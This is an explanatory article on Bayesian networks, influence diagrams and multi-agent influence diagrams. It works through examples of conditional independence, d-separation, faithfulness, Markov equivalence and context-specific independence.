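# Bayesian networks and influence diagrams for decisions and games: what each can and cannot represent

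## Decisions, games and the graphs that describe them

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow wherever one quantity depends directly on another and a table of probabilities for each quantity. An influence diagram adds one decision maker's choices and the things that person values. Arrows into a choice, called information links, show what the decision maker knows when making it. A multi-agent influence diagram describes a game by including several decision makers, each with their own choices and values.

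All three are alternatives to two older formats, tables and trees. A table has an entry for every combination of events, and a tree has a branch for every possible sequence of events. Comparing these formats requires a few ideas from probability, graph theory and game theory.

### Conditional probability and independence

The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds. It equals the probability that both A and B hold, divided by the probability of B.

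Koller and Friedman (2009), in *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a chapter of their textbook, imagine a company that wants to hire intelligent graduates. It cannot observe intelligence, but it can see scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. They give the four combinations these probabilities:

| | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
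| High intelligence | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.725 | 0.275 | 1 |

A list like this, with a probability for every combination of values, is a joint distribution. Before the company sees a score, it gives a graduate a 30% chance of high intelligence. After a high score the chance is 0.24 / 0.275, or about 87%. After a low score it is 0.06 / 0.725, or about 8%.

Now suppose the company also sees the graduate's grade in a course. An intelligent graduate gets an A with probability 0.74, and a less intelligent one with probability 0.2. Score and grade then carry information about each other. Someone with a high score has about a 67% chance of an A, and someone with a low score about 24%.

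That connection runs entirely through intelligence, however. Once the company knows that a graduate is intelligent, the chance of an A is 74% whatever the score. Score and grade are conditionally independent given intelligence:

P(grade | intelligence, score) = P(grade | intelligence)

This is an assumption about the world. Koller and Friedman point out that it would fail if, for example, skill at timed exams raised both the score and the grade.

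Where the assumption holds, the model needs fewer numbers. With three possible grades, the joint distribution has twelve entries, of which eleven are free because the twelve must sum to one. Conditional independence reduces the eleven to seven: one for the share of intelligent graduates, one score probability for each level of intelligence, and two grade probabilities for each level. The factored version is also easier to extend. Adding the grade to a joint table means writing twelve new numbers, whereas the factored version needs only the grade probabilities, and the figures for intelligence and score stay the same.

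### Arrows, parents and paths

A graph is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. Koller and Friedman extend their example to five nodes. The difficulty of the course now affects the grade too, and a professor who never remembers her students writes each of them a recommendation letter on the strength of the grade alone. The arrows are:

- difficulty → grade
- intelligence → grade
- intelligence → score
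- grade → letter

Each arrow points from a parent node to its child. Grade has two parents, difficulty and intelligence. A node's descendants are its children, their children, and so on, so grade and letter are both descendants of difficulty.

A path is a route through the graph that visits no node twice, and it may run against the arrows. For example, difficulty, grade, intelligence, score is a path, even though the step from grade to intelligence runs against the arrow. A directed path follows the arrows at every step. A cycle is a route that follows the arrows and returns to its starting node. Bayesian networks and both kinds of influence diagram cannot contain cycles, so each is a directed acyclic graph.

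Missing arrows represent independence assumptions. No arrow runs from intelligence to letter, because the professor looks only at the grade. Once the grade is known, the student's intelligence therefore gives no further information about the letter. The d-separation test examines the paths in a graph to find the independences that the graph guarantees.

### Choices under uncertainty

Comparing choices requires a measure of how good their outcomes are. A utility, or payoff, is a number for how much someone likes an outcome. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

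A player's utility can depend on more than money. Bonanno (2015), an open-access game theory textbook, illustrates this with an example from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Sarah and Steven each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they get $50,000 each; if only one steals, that player takes $100,000; if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never leaves Sarah with less money, so she should steal if she cares only about her own winnings, but she does better to split if she values fairness and wishes Steven well. Bonanno therefore calls a table of outcomes without preferences a "game-frame", which becomes a game only when the players' preferences are added.

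A decision tree shows one person's problem in the order it unfolds. Some nodes are choices and others are chance events, and each branch ends in a utility. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) has a hiring example whose utilities could be used in such a tree. A firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one. It loses 1 by turning away a hard worker and nothing by turning away a lazy one.

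Suppose first that the firm knows nothing about an applicant except that a share p of all applicants work hard. Its tree begins with the choice to hire or reject, and each option leads to a chance node for the applicant's temperament. One solves the tree backwards from its ends, averaging at the chance nodes and taking the best option at the decision nodes. Hiring is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 and rejecting is worth −p, so hiring is better when p is above one third.

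If the firm could see a test result before choosing, the tree would have to start with the result and repeat the whole choice under each possible score, and this repetition makes trees grow.

### Games, information and equilibrium

In a game, several players make choices, and each player's payoff can depend on what the others do. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe an internet provider that chooses between high and low quality while a customer decides whether to buy. Neither sees the other's choice. In one version the contract lets the customer cancel a poor service, and the payoffs are as follows, with the provider's first:

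| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low quality | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. High quality with a purchase is an equilibrium because if either side switched alone, its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Low quality with no purchase is another, because switching alone would reduce either side's payoff from 1 to 0. Both players prefer the first, but the definition gives no basis for choosing between the two equilibria.

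The strategies so far are pure, meaning that each player picks one option. A player may also randomise. If the provider and the customer each toss a fair coin, every option in the table has an expected payoff of 1. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the coin tosses form a third equilibrium.

In some games, the only equilibrium requires players to randomise. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* shows that in equilibrium both players must show heads or tails with equal probability, which gives the first player an expected payoff of zero. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

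The table does not show who moves when or what they know. A game tree, also called the extensive form, shows both. It has a branch for every possible course of play, assigns each node to a player or to chance, and ends each branch with a payoff for every player. An information set groups the nodes that a player cannot tell apart, and the player must use the same rule at all of them. In the tree for the quality game, the provider moves first and the customer has two nodes, one after high quality and one after low. The customer cannot see the quality, so the two nodes form a single information set. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, use the same device for an adversary who must decide whether to attack without knowing if a threat of retaliation is a bluff.

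Information can change the result even when every payoff stays the same. In the quality game without the cancellation clause, the provider earns 3 by selling a poor service, so low quality is better for the provider whatever the customer does. The customer can work this out, and the only equilibrium is low quality and no sale, with a payoff of 1 each. If the customer can inspect the service before buying, the information set splits in two. A sensible customer then buys if quality is high and refuses if it is low. A provider who foresees this offers high quality, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

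The hiring example becomes a game when the applicant also has a choice. In the version by Hammond and colleagues, chance first determines whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. The worker, who knows their own temperament, then decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated system sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and either offers them the job or rejects them. Each of these three steps has two possible outcomes, so the game tree has eight paths from root to leaf. The firm has four decision nodes in two information sets, one for graduates and one for everyone else.

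A strategy in a tree specifies an action for each of the player's information sets. So although the firm acts only once in any play of the game, it has four pure strategies: hire everyone, hire no one, hire only graduates, or hire only non-graduates. To randomise, it can set a separate probability of hiring at each information set.

### Why tables and trees grow too large

Each additional two-valued variable doubles the size of a joint probability table, so a table for twenty of them has 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries. Koller and Friedman point out that tables this large take a lot of memory to store and a lot of computation to use. They add that no expert could fill one in, because the entries are tiny probabilities of combinations that nobody thinks about, and that estimating the entries from data would take an impractically large number of observations.

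A Bayesian network can need far fewer numbers than a full joint table when each variable has few parents. For each two-valued variable, it needs one number per combination of the parents' values, so twenty such variables with at most two parents each need no more than 80 numbers. *Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) contains an example with 24 variables, a few of which have as many as four parents. The network needs 95 numbers, while the joint table has 16,777,216 entries.

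Trees have the same problem. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) gives the example of a road being built from north to south through empty land. Each owner decides what to build when the road reaches their plot. Owners know how suitable their own land is, and they can see what has been built immediately to the north on both sides of the road, but no further.

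If ten owners have two options each, and each plot is either suitable or unsuitable, any game tree must split twenty times, making 1,048,576 branches with ten payoffs each. But each owner's utility depends on only five things: whether the plot is suitable, what the owner builds, and what is built to the north, to the south and across the road. A multi-agent influence diagram can therefore represent the whole problem with ten probabilities and ten utility tables of at most 32 entries each. An eleventh owner would add at most 33 numbers to the diagram but would quadruple the number of branches in the tree.

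A naive diagram can also be exponentially larger than the game tree. Koller and Milch note that this can happen in games with naturally lopsided trees, in which different moves lead to quite different sequences of later decisions.

### Three senses of "represent"

Whether a format can "represent" a problem may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ.

A problem is **expressible** in a format if one can write it down in that format. An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram cannot express a game whose players disagree about which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that mistakes a test of its honesty for a test of its capabilities.

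**Compact** means that the description stays small as the problem grows, as with the 95 numbers that replace nearly 17 million.

**Readable** means that one can see the structure of the problem in the graph without looking at the numbers. The missing arrow from intelligence to letter is an example. A network with an arrow between every pair of variables is the least readable, because it can represent any joint distribution but its graph shows no independence.

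These senses of "represent" are easy to confuse. *Structured probability models*, a set of lecture notes, states both that Bayesian networks can represent an arbitrary joint distribution and that they "cannot represent all possible conditional independence structures". Both are true, because the first concerns which distributions a network can express and the second concerns which independences can be read from its graph. Compactness is a separate matter. For four two-valued variables, a network with every possible arrow needs 15 numbers, as many as the joint table, while a network with no arrows needs four.

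Foxabbott and colleagues describe multi-agent influence diagrams as equivalent to game trees but "more compact and informative". Equivalent here means that one can convert a game from either format into the other and keep the players' expected utilities. This does not determine how large the converted game will be or how much of its structure a reader will still be able to see.

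## How a Bayesian network encodes conditional independence

A Bayesian network combines a directed acyclic graph with a conditional probability distribution for each variable given its parents. The product of these distributions is the joint distribution:

P(x1, ..., xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × ... × P(xn | parents of xn)

This formula is the network's factorisation. A variable without parents contributes its unconditional probability.

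### Multiplying small tables

Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a paper first published in 1988, take a wet pavement as their example. Rain or a broken pipe can make it wet, and someone may slip on it. If the season affects both the chance of rain and the chance that a pipe breaks, the graph has five nodes and these arrows:

- season → rain
- season → broken pipe
- rain → wet pavement
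- broken pipe → wet pavement
- wet pavement → slip

The factorisation is then:

P(season, rain, pipe, wet, slip) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(pipe | season) × P(wet | rain, pipe) × P(slip | wet)

A variable with k values needs k − 1 numbers for each combination of its parents' values. If all five variables have two values, the season needs one number, rain and the pipe need two each, the pavement needs four, and the slip needs two. The total is 11, compared with 31 for the full joint table. The student network, with three possible grades and a letter that is either strong or weak, needs 15 numbers, compared with 47 for its full joint table.

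Any joint distribution equals a product in which each variable is conditioned on all the variables before it, so the last factor here would be P(slip | season, rain, pipe, wet). Writing P(slip | wet) instead assumes that the season, the rain and the pipe give no further information about slipping once we know whether the pavement is wet. In general, each variable in a Bayesian network is independent of its non-descendants given its parents.

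### Chains, forks and colliders

Many other independences follow from the ones built into the factorisation. The d-separation test finds them by classifying each intermediate node on a path as one of three types, according to how the path's arrows point on either side of it.

In a **chain**, such as rain → wet pavement → slip, the arrows all point in the same direction. Rain makes slipping more likely, but only by wetting the pavement. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, rain and slipping are independent, so observing the middle node blocks the path.

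In a **fork**, such as rain ← season → broken pipe, both arrows leave the middle node. Rain and broken pipes may go together because both are more common in winter. Observing the season again blocks the path, since the factorisation gives

P(rain, pipe | season) = P(rain | season) × P(pipe | season)

In the hiring example, intelligence was the middle of a fork between the test score and the grade.

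In a **collider**, such as rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe, both arrows enter the middle node and the rule is reversed, so the path is blocked until someone observes the pavement. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Causality and Semantic Separation*. Procrastination and test anxiety both affect exam grades but are otherwise unrelated. Among students with low grades, the two are associated, because a student who did not procrastinate is more likely to have been anxious.

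### A collider in numbers

Suppose a smoke alarm sounds if someone burns the toast or if steam drifts out of the shower, and never otherwise. Each happens on a given morning with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| | Steam | No steam |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt toast | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| No burnt toast | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The alarm sounds in every case but the last, so the probability that it sounds is 0.19. The probability of burnt toast is 0.1 before anyone hears the alarm and rises to 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53, once it sounds. If someone then finds steam in the hallway, the probability of burnt toast falls back to 0.01 / 0.10, or 0.1. Geiger and Pearl describe this as one cause "explaining away" the observation, which lowers the probability of the other cause.

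The probability falls back to 0.1 because steam is certain to set off this alarm. Once we know there is steam, the sound carries no information about the toast. But if there is no steam, the alarm proves that the toast is burnt. An independence that holds for only one value of a variable is called context-specific, and the arrows cannot show it.

Observing a descendant of the collider has a similar, usually weaker, effect. Suppose a neighbour complains with probability 0.9 if the alarm sounds, and with probability 0.05 if it does not. The probability of burnt toast is then as follows:

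| Known so far | Nothing about steam | Steam | No steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The alarm sounded | 0.53 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| The neighbour complained | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Steam makes a difference only in the second and third rows. In the third, nobody has heard the alarm itself, but the complaint is evidence that it sounded, and this is enough to make the alarm's causes dependent.

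The alarm also shows why the order of the variables matters when building a network. Geiger and Pearl describe a general recipe in which one orders the variables, then chooses as each variable's parents a smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. With toast and steam first and the alarm last, this gives the collider and needs six numbers. With the alarm first, the network has arrows from the alarm to both causes and another between toast and steam, because they are dependent given the alarm. This network represents the same distribution but needs seven numbers, and its graph no longer shows that toast and steam are independent.

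### Testing a query

The complete rule combines the three cases. A path between two variables is open, given a set of observed variables, if it meets both of these conditions:

- every collider on the path is observed or has an observed descendant
- no other node on the path is observed

If no path between the two variables is open, the observed set d-separates them. A node can be a collider on one path but not on another. The wet pavement is a collider on the path from rain to the broken pipe, but it is the middle node of a chain on the path from rain to the slip.

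In the pavement graph, for example, two paths connect rain and the broken pipe. One is rain ← season → pipe, with a fork at the season, and the other is rain → wet ← pipe, with a collider at the pavement.

| Observed | Path through the season | Path through the pavement | d-separated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Open | Blocked | No |
| Season | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| Season and slip | Blocked | Open | No |

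So rain and the pipe are independent given the season. If we also know that someone has slipped, the network no longer guarantees this independence, because slipping is a descendant of the collider.

d-separation can be checked without listing every path, though the number of paths in a large graph can be enormous. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1989) gives an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of arrows. The algorithm first marks every node that is observed or has an observed descendant. It then searches outwards from the starting variable along the arrows in either direction, passing through a collider only if it is marked and through any other node only if it is unobserved. The observed set d-separates the starting variable from every unobserved node that the search does not reach.

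Geiger and colleagues also describe an alternative by Lauritzen and others that is easy to do by hand. One keeps only the nodes in the query and their ancestors, links any two that share a child, and removes the arrowheads. The variables are d-separated if every remaining path between them passes through an observed node. For rain and the pipe given the season, the pavement and the slip are removed, and the only path left is rain – season – pipe. It passes through the observed season, so rain and the pipe are d-separated. If the slip is observed too, all five nodes stay, and rain and the pipe are linked directly because they share a child, so they are not d-separated.

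The d-separation test also shows which of a network's probabilities are needed to answer a question. Geiger and colleagues give each node an extra parent representing its table of probabilities. A table can affect the answer only if the observed variables do not d-separate this extra parent from the variable in question. In the pavement network, finding the probability of rain requires only the tables for the season and for rain, which hold three of the 11 numbers, but finding it given that someone slipped requires all 11.

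### Why the test can be trusted

Geiger and colleagues state the theorem behind d-separation: a set Z d-separates X from Y in a graph if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in *every* distribution that factorises according to that graph. The "only if" half is soundness, meaning that any independence identified by d-separation holds in all such distributions. The "if" half is completeness, meaning that if a path between X and Y is open given Z, then X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution.

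Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, first published in 1988, prove soundness from four rules that conditional independence always obeys. With X ⊥ Y | Z for "X is independent of Y given Z", they are:

- **Symmetry:** if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z.
- **Decomposition:** if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z.
- **Weak union:** if X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z, then X ⊥ W | (Z, Y).
- **Contraction:** if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z, Y), then X ⊥ (Y, W) | Z.

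The proof adds the variables one at a time, parents before children, and shows that the test remains correct at each step. Suppose the test is correct for the smaller graph, and we add a variable N that Z d-separates from Y. Z must also d-separate Y from any parent of N outside Z, since otherwise an open path would run from Y through that parent to N. Because the test is correct for the smaller graph, these parents are independent of Y given Z. The factorisation makes N independent of all other earlier variables given its parents. By contraction, these two facts imply that N is independent of Y given Z. A similar argument works if N is observed, because N can only be a collider at this stage and observing it blocks no paths.

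To prove completeness, Geiger and Pearl construct a distribution in which the dependence occurs. They take an open path with as few colliders as possible and keep only its arrows, plus a directed path from each unobserved collider to an observed descendant. They can drop the other arrows because a variable's probability table need not depend on all of its parents. In the remaining graph, at most one route joins any two nodes. They then give the variables a normal distribution in which correlations weaken with distance along the route, and calculate that the two ends remain correlated given Z. For rain and the broken pipe given the season and a slip, this leaves two causes, their common effect and a consequence of that effect. The example with the smoke alarm and the neighbour has the same structure, and the dependence is visible in the numbers above.

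This produces a separate distribution for each dependence. Geiger and Pearl then combine them into a single distribution with exactly the independences that the graph guarantees. Each variable in it is a list with one entry from each of the separate distributions, and an independence holds for the lists only if it holds in all of those distributions. The variables may need a great many values, and Geiger and Pearl could only conjecture that two-valued variables were enough. Meek (2013, first published in 1995) proved in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* that such a distribution exists for every graph and any fixed number of values per variable, as long as each variable has at least two.

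Parts of this theory now have computer-checked proofs. Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness*, verified an interventional version of soundness for all finite directed acyclic graphs, and the ordinary, observational version for the chain, the fork and the collider.

Zhang and colleagues proved by computer that d-separation matches a definition that uses no probabilities. In this definition, each variable is a function of its parents and its own background term. The test for separation is to change X, adjust background terms upstream of any observed variable that has moved until it returns to its old value, and check whether Y has changed. X and Y are separated if Y can never change, whatever the functions are. For example, suppose W is a collider with parents X and Y, equals 1 when exactly one of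 them is 1, and is observed to be 1. If X goes from 0 to 1, one way to restore W is to change Y from 1 to 0. The collider rule therefore reflects how the variables constrain one another and does not depend on probability.

### Faithfulness

Completeness concerns only the independences that all distributions on a graph share. A particular distribution may have others because of its specific probability values. A distribution is **faithful** to a graph if its independences are exactly the ones that d-separation finds.

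Two coin flips give a simple example of an unfaithful distribution. Each coin has an arrow into a third variable, which records whether the coins match. If both coins are fair, the chance of a match is one half whatever the first coin shows, so the first coin and the match are independent despite the arrow between them. If the second coin instead lands heads 60% of the time, they are dependent, because the chance of a match is 60% when the first coin shows heads and 40% when it shows tails.

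Effects can also cancel. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) describes a room in which opening a window lets in cold air but also makes a thermostat turn up the heating. If the heating exactly offsets the cold air, the window and the room temperature are independent, although two open paths connect them.

A third source is determinism, which *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) calls common in practice. In the smoke alarm example, anyone who knows about both the toast and the steam also knows whether the alarm sounded, so hearing it gives them no new information about whether the neighbour will complain. Alarm and complaint are therefore independent given toast and steam, even though an arrow joins them, so no set of variables can d-separate them. Geiger and Pearl mention an extended test for such networks, in which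 a path is also blocked if the observed variables fully determine a node on it.

How often does this happen? Meek proved that for discrete variables almost all choices of numbers give a faithful distribution. Every extra independence requires the numbers to satisfy certain equations. In the graph with two coins, let q be the probability that the second coin shows heads, and let the third variable have any table of probabilities, with a, b, c and d as the chances of a "yes" after heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails. If the first coin can land either way, it is independent of the third variable only if

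qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d

Some choices of numbers satisfy this equation, but most do not. By completeness, the same is true of every independence that the graph does not imply. The solutions of such an equation have zero volume in the space of possible numbers, just as a curve has zero area in a square. A graph has only finitely many possible extra independences, so all their solutions together also have zero volume. Numbers drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore give a faithful network with probability one.

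Boeken and colleagues extended this result beyond discrete and normal variables. They showed that, for any graph, an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful distribution faithful, and that small enough changes leave a faithful distribution faithful.

These results show that unfaithfulness is rare when a network's parameters are chosen at random, but not that it is rare in real systems, where thermostats are designed to cancel disturbances and alarms follow fixed rules. Nearly unfaithful distributions also make it harder to learn a graph from data, as Meek noted, because a very weak dependence looks like independence in a limited sample.

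Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often networks come close to violating faithfulness. They generated random networks of normal variables, with the strength of each arrow drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and looked for pairs of variables that were not d-separated by some set of the others but had a correlation close to zero given that set. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, about 90% of the networks contained such a correlation within 0.01 of zero, and about 70% contained one within 0.001. The proportion rose with the number of variables and arrows. Excluding weak arrows lowered it considerably when the graph was a tree, but hardly at all in graphs with many alternative routes between variables, where even strong effects can cancel.

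This matters when someone infers a missing arrow from an observed independence. It does not affect reading independences from a given network, because soundness does not require faithfulness.

### Different arrows, same independences

Even a perfectly faithful distribution does not generally determine the graph. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, compare four graphs on three variables:

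- a → b → c
- a ← b ← c
- a ← b → c
- a → b ← c

The first three graphs all make a and c independent given b, and they can represent exactly the same distributions. Since P(a) × P(b | a) and P(b) × P(a | b) both equal P(a, b), one can calculate the tables for any of these graphs from the tables for another. The collider instead makes a and c independent when b is unobserved, and generally dependent when b is known.

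Graphs that encode the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl give a simple rule for recognising them. Two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent if and only if they have

- the same adjacencies, meaning that the same pairs of nodes have an arrow between them in one direction or the other, and
- the same unshielded colliders, meaning colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them.

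Both features follow from d-separation alone. No set can block a direct arrow, and two nodes with no arrow between them are always d-separated by the union of their parent sets. Two nodes are therefore adjacent exactly when no set d-separates them. Suppose two non-adjacent nodes a and b share a neighbour c. If c is a collider between them, observing it opens a path, so no set that contains c can separate them. If c is the middle of a chain or fork, every separating set must contain it. Equivalent graphs must therefore agree on both features. For the converse, Verma and Pearl show that if two graphs agree on both, every open path in one has a counterpart in the other.

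In the pavement graph, rain and the broken pipe are not adjacent, so their arrows into the wet pavement form an unshielded collider and cannot change direction. The arrow from the pavement to the slip cannot change either, because reversing it would create new unshielded colliders at the pavement. The two arrows at the season may form a fork, or a chain in either direction, but they may not both point at the season. This leaves exactly three equivalent graphs. A single diagram, which Verma and Pearl call a pattern, can represent all three by omitting the arrowheads on the two links at the season.

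*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) cites a result by Chickering that an arrow from v to w can be reversed without changing the independences exactly when v and w have the same parents, apart from v itself. The arrow from season to rain can be reversed because neither node has any other parent. Reversing the arrow from pavement to slip would change the independences, because rain and the pipe are parents of the pavement but not of the slip.

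The number of equivalent graphs varies widely. If every pair of n variables is adjacent, the graph encodes no independences, so all n! orderings of the variables give equivalent graphs. For ten variables, that is 3,628,800 graphs. But *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) reports that sets of equivalent graphs on ten variables contain 3.731 graphs on average, and that about a quarter of the sets contain a single graph.

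That average gives every possible graph equal weight, and most possible graphs have many arrows. Jahn and colleagues argue that useful real-world graphs are likely to be sparse, and they prove that for random sparse graphs the number of equivalent graphs grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. Sparse graphs of this kind contain many separate arrows from a node without parents to a node with no other parent. Each can be reversed independently, so k of them give at least 2^k equivalent graphs. In such graphs, observed independences alone don't determine the direction of many arrows, so reading those arrows as causes requires further assumptions or experiments.

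## What the graph of a Bayesian network cannot show

A Bayesian network with every possible arrow can express any joint distribution, so the format's limits concern how many numbers the tables need and which independences a reader can find in the graph.

We call a graph valid for a distribution if every independence implied by d-separation in the graph holds in the distribution. Every distribution has a valid graph, but for some distributions, every valid graph leaves out at least one independence that holds.

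### Four people in a ring

Suppose an infection spreads among four people. Ana and Cleo each meet Ben and Dan, but Ana never meets Cleo and Ben never meets Dan. The lecture notes *Markov Networks* use a similar contact pattern and assume that infection travels only between people who meet. Ana's infection status is then independent of Cleo's once we know whether Ben and Dan are infected, and Ben's is independent of Dan's once we know whether Ana and Cleo are. No other independences hold among the four.

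No directed acyclic graph represents exactly these two independences. Two nodes are adjacent exactly when no set d-separates them, so the arrows would have to join the four pairs who meet and no others. In any acyclic graph, at least one node has no outgoing arrows. Suppose it is Cleo. The arrows from Ben and Dan then both point at her, which makes her a collider, and observing her opens the path between them. Ana and Cleo together therefore fail to d-separate Ben and Dan, but the second independence requires that they do. The same argument works if the node is any of the other three people.

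A Bayesian network can still express the distribution if it has a fifth arrow. For example, the arrows can run from Ben to Dan and from both of them to Ana and to Cleo. This graph shows that Ana and Cleo are independent given Ben and Dan, but it no longer shows that Ben and Dan are independent given Ana and Cleo. Specifying the distribution with this graph takes 11 numbers.

An undirected graph has no such difficulty. In a Markov network, which has plain links instead of arrows, two variables are independent given a set of others if every path between them passes through that set. The ring of four links shows the two independences and nothing else. *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the matching factorisation, with one factor for each link:

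P(a, b, c, d) = φ1(a, b) × φ2(b, c) × φ3(c, d) × φ4(d, a) / Z

Each φ is a table of weights, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Once we fix b and d, the product splits into a part with only a and a part with only c, so Ana and Cleo are independent. If all the weights are positive, the ring has eight free numbers, one for each person and one for each link.

The weights are harder to interpret than conditional probabilities, however. Suppose a link has weight 2 when the two people it connects have the same status and weight 1 when they differ. The combination in which all four people are infected then has weight 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. To find its probability, we have to divide by the total weight of all 16 possible combinations, which is 82. The probability is therefore 16/82, or about 20%.

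According to *Markov Networks*, a directed graph can show exactly the same independences as an undirected one if and only if every loop of four or more nodes in the undirected graph has a link between two nodes that are not neighbours on the loop.

Undirected graphs cannot represent the independence in a collider. O'Reilly's *Bayesian Networks*, an excerpt from the textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of a bell whose sound depends on two coins. A Markov network has to link the coins because the bell depends on both, so it cannot show that they are independent. A Bayesian network can show this with only an arrow from each coin to the bell.

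### Two coins and their exclusive-or

The earlier example of an unfaithful distribution used two fair coins and a variable that records whether they match. The opposite variable, which records whether exactly one coin lands heads, is the exclusive-or of the two coins.

| First coin | Second coin | Exactly one head | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | No | 1/4 |
| Heads | Tails | Yes | 1/4 |
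| Tails | Heads | Yes | 1/4 |
| Tails | Tails | No | 1/4 |

For any two columns of outcomes, each of the four combinations of values has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so every pair of variables is independent. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024) also derives this result step by step. But any two variables together determine the third.

A valid graph for this distribution must have at least two arrows, because a graph with fewer would imply that at least one variable is independent of the other two taken together, which is false here. But each arrow joins two variables that are independent, and no set can d-separate adjacent nodes. Every valid graph therefore fails to show at least two of the three pairwise independences.

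Among graphs with exactly two arrows, only a collider is valid. A chain or a fork would make the two end variables independent given the middle one, but once the middle one is known, each end determines the other. Any of the three variables can be the collider, so we cannot tell from the probabilities which two were the coins. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) traces the first example of this kind to Bernstein in 1927.

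One could draw all three colliders, each of which shows a different independence. More generally, Verma and Pearl prove that if one draws a graph for every ordering of the variables and every permissible choice of parents, each independence appears in at least one of the graphs. This is rarely practical because the number of orderings grows so quickly.

The example still works when the third variable is a noisy function of the coins. Marx and colleagues reverse its value with some probability below one half, and every pair remains independent. As before, the coins must be exactly fair.

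Such distributions cause problems for methods that learn a graph from data by testing a few variables at a time. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) extends the example to parity, which records whether the number of heads among several coins is odd. With ten fair coins, parity is independent of any nine of them together, so the dependence appears only when all ten are considered. The paper concedes that relationships like this may be uncommon in nature.

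### Independence in one context

Context-specific independences, like the one in the smoke alarm example, are much easier to find. Poole and Zhang (2011), in *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of a house with air conditioning. When the air conditioning is off, the inside temperature depends on the outside temperature. When it is on, the inside temperature depends on the thermostat setting instead. The network needs arrows into the inside temperature from the outside temperature, the thermostat setting, and the state of the air conditioning, because each matters some of the time.

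Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first published in 1996, define this kind of independence formally. X and Y are independent given Z in the context c if

P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c)

for all values of Y and Z that can occur together with c. The context assigns particular values to some variables, such as "air conditioning on". Ordinary conditional independence requires the equation to hold for every value of those variables.

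A table with an entry for every combination of parents repeats the same number wherever a parent makes no difference. Boutilier and colleagues store the probabilities in a tree instead, which asks about a parent only where the answer matters. For the chance that the house is warm, the tree might be:

- air conditioning off
  - hot outside: 0.9
  - mild outside: 0.3
- air conditioning on
  - thermostat set high: 0.6
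  - thermostat set low: 0.1

The full table has eight entries and the tree has four. The difference grows with the number of parents. Suppose that open windows also matter when the air conditioning is off, and that a clogged filter matters when it is on. With five two-valued parents, the full table has 32 entries, but the tree has eight, four for each setting of the air conditioning.

Savings like this matter when people have to estimate the probabilities. Kumar and Kuželka (2021), in *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting*, consider a fever that ten diseases can cause. A doctor would have to estimate 1,024 probabilities to fill in the full table. If one disease always causes a high fever, the other nine don't change the probability of a high fever in a patient who has it, so a single entry replaces 512. Koller's lecture slides, *Tree Structured CPDs*, report a reduction from 145 parameters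 to 55 for Microsoft's troubleshooters.

### Deleting idle arrows

Boutilier and colleagues also give a test for finding context-specific independences:

1. Fix the context.
2. Delete every arrow that is idle in it, meaning that the parent's value makes no difference to the child given the context.
3. Apply d-separation to the remaining graph, with the context variables among the observed ones.

A tree makes the second step easy, because an arrow must be idle if no branch compatible with the context asks about that parent.

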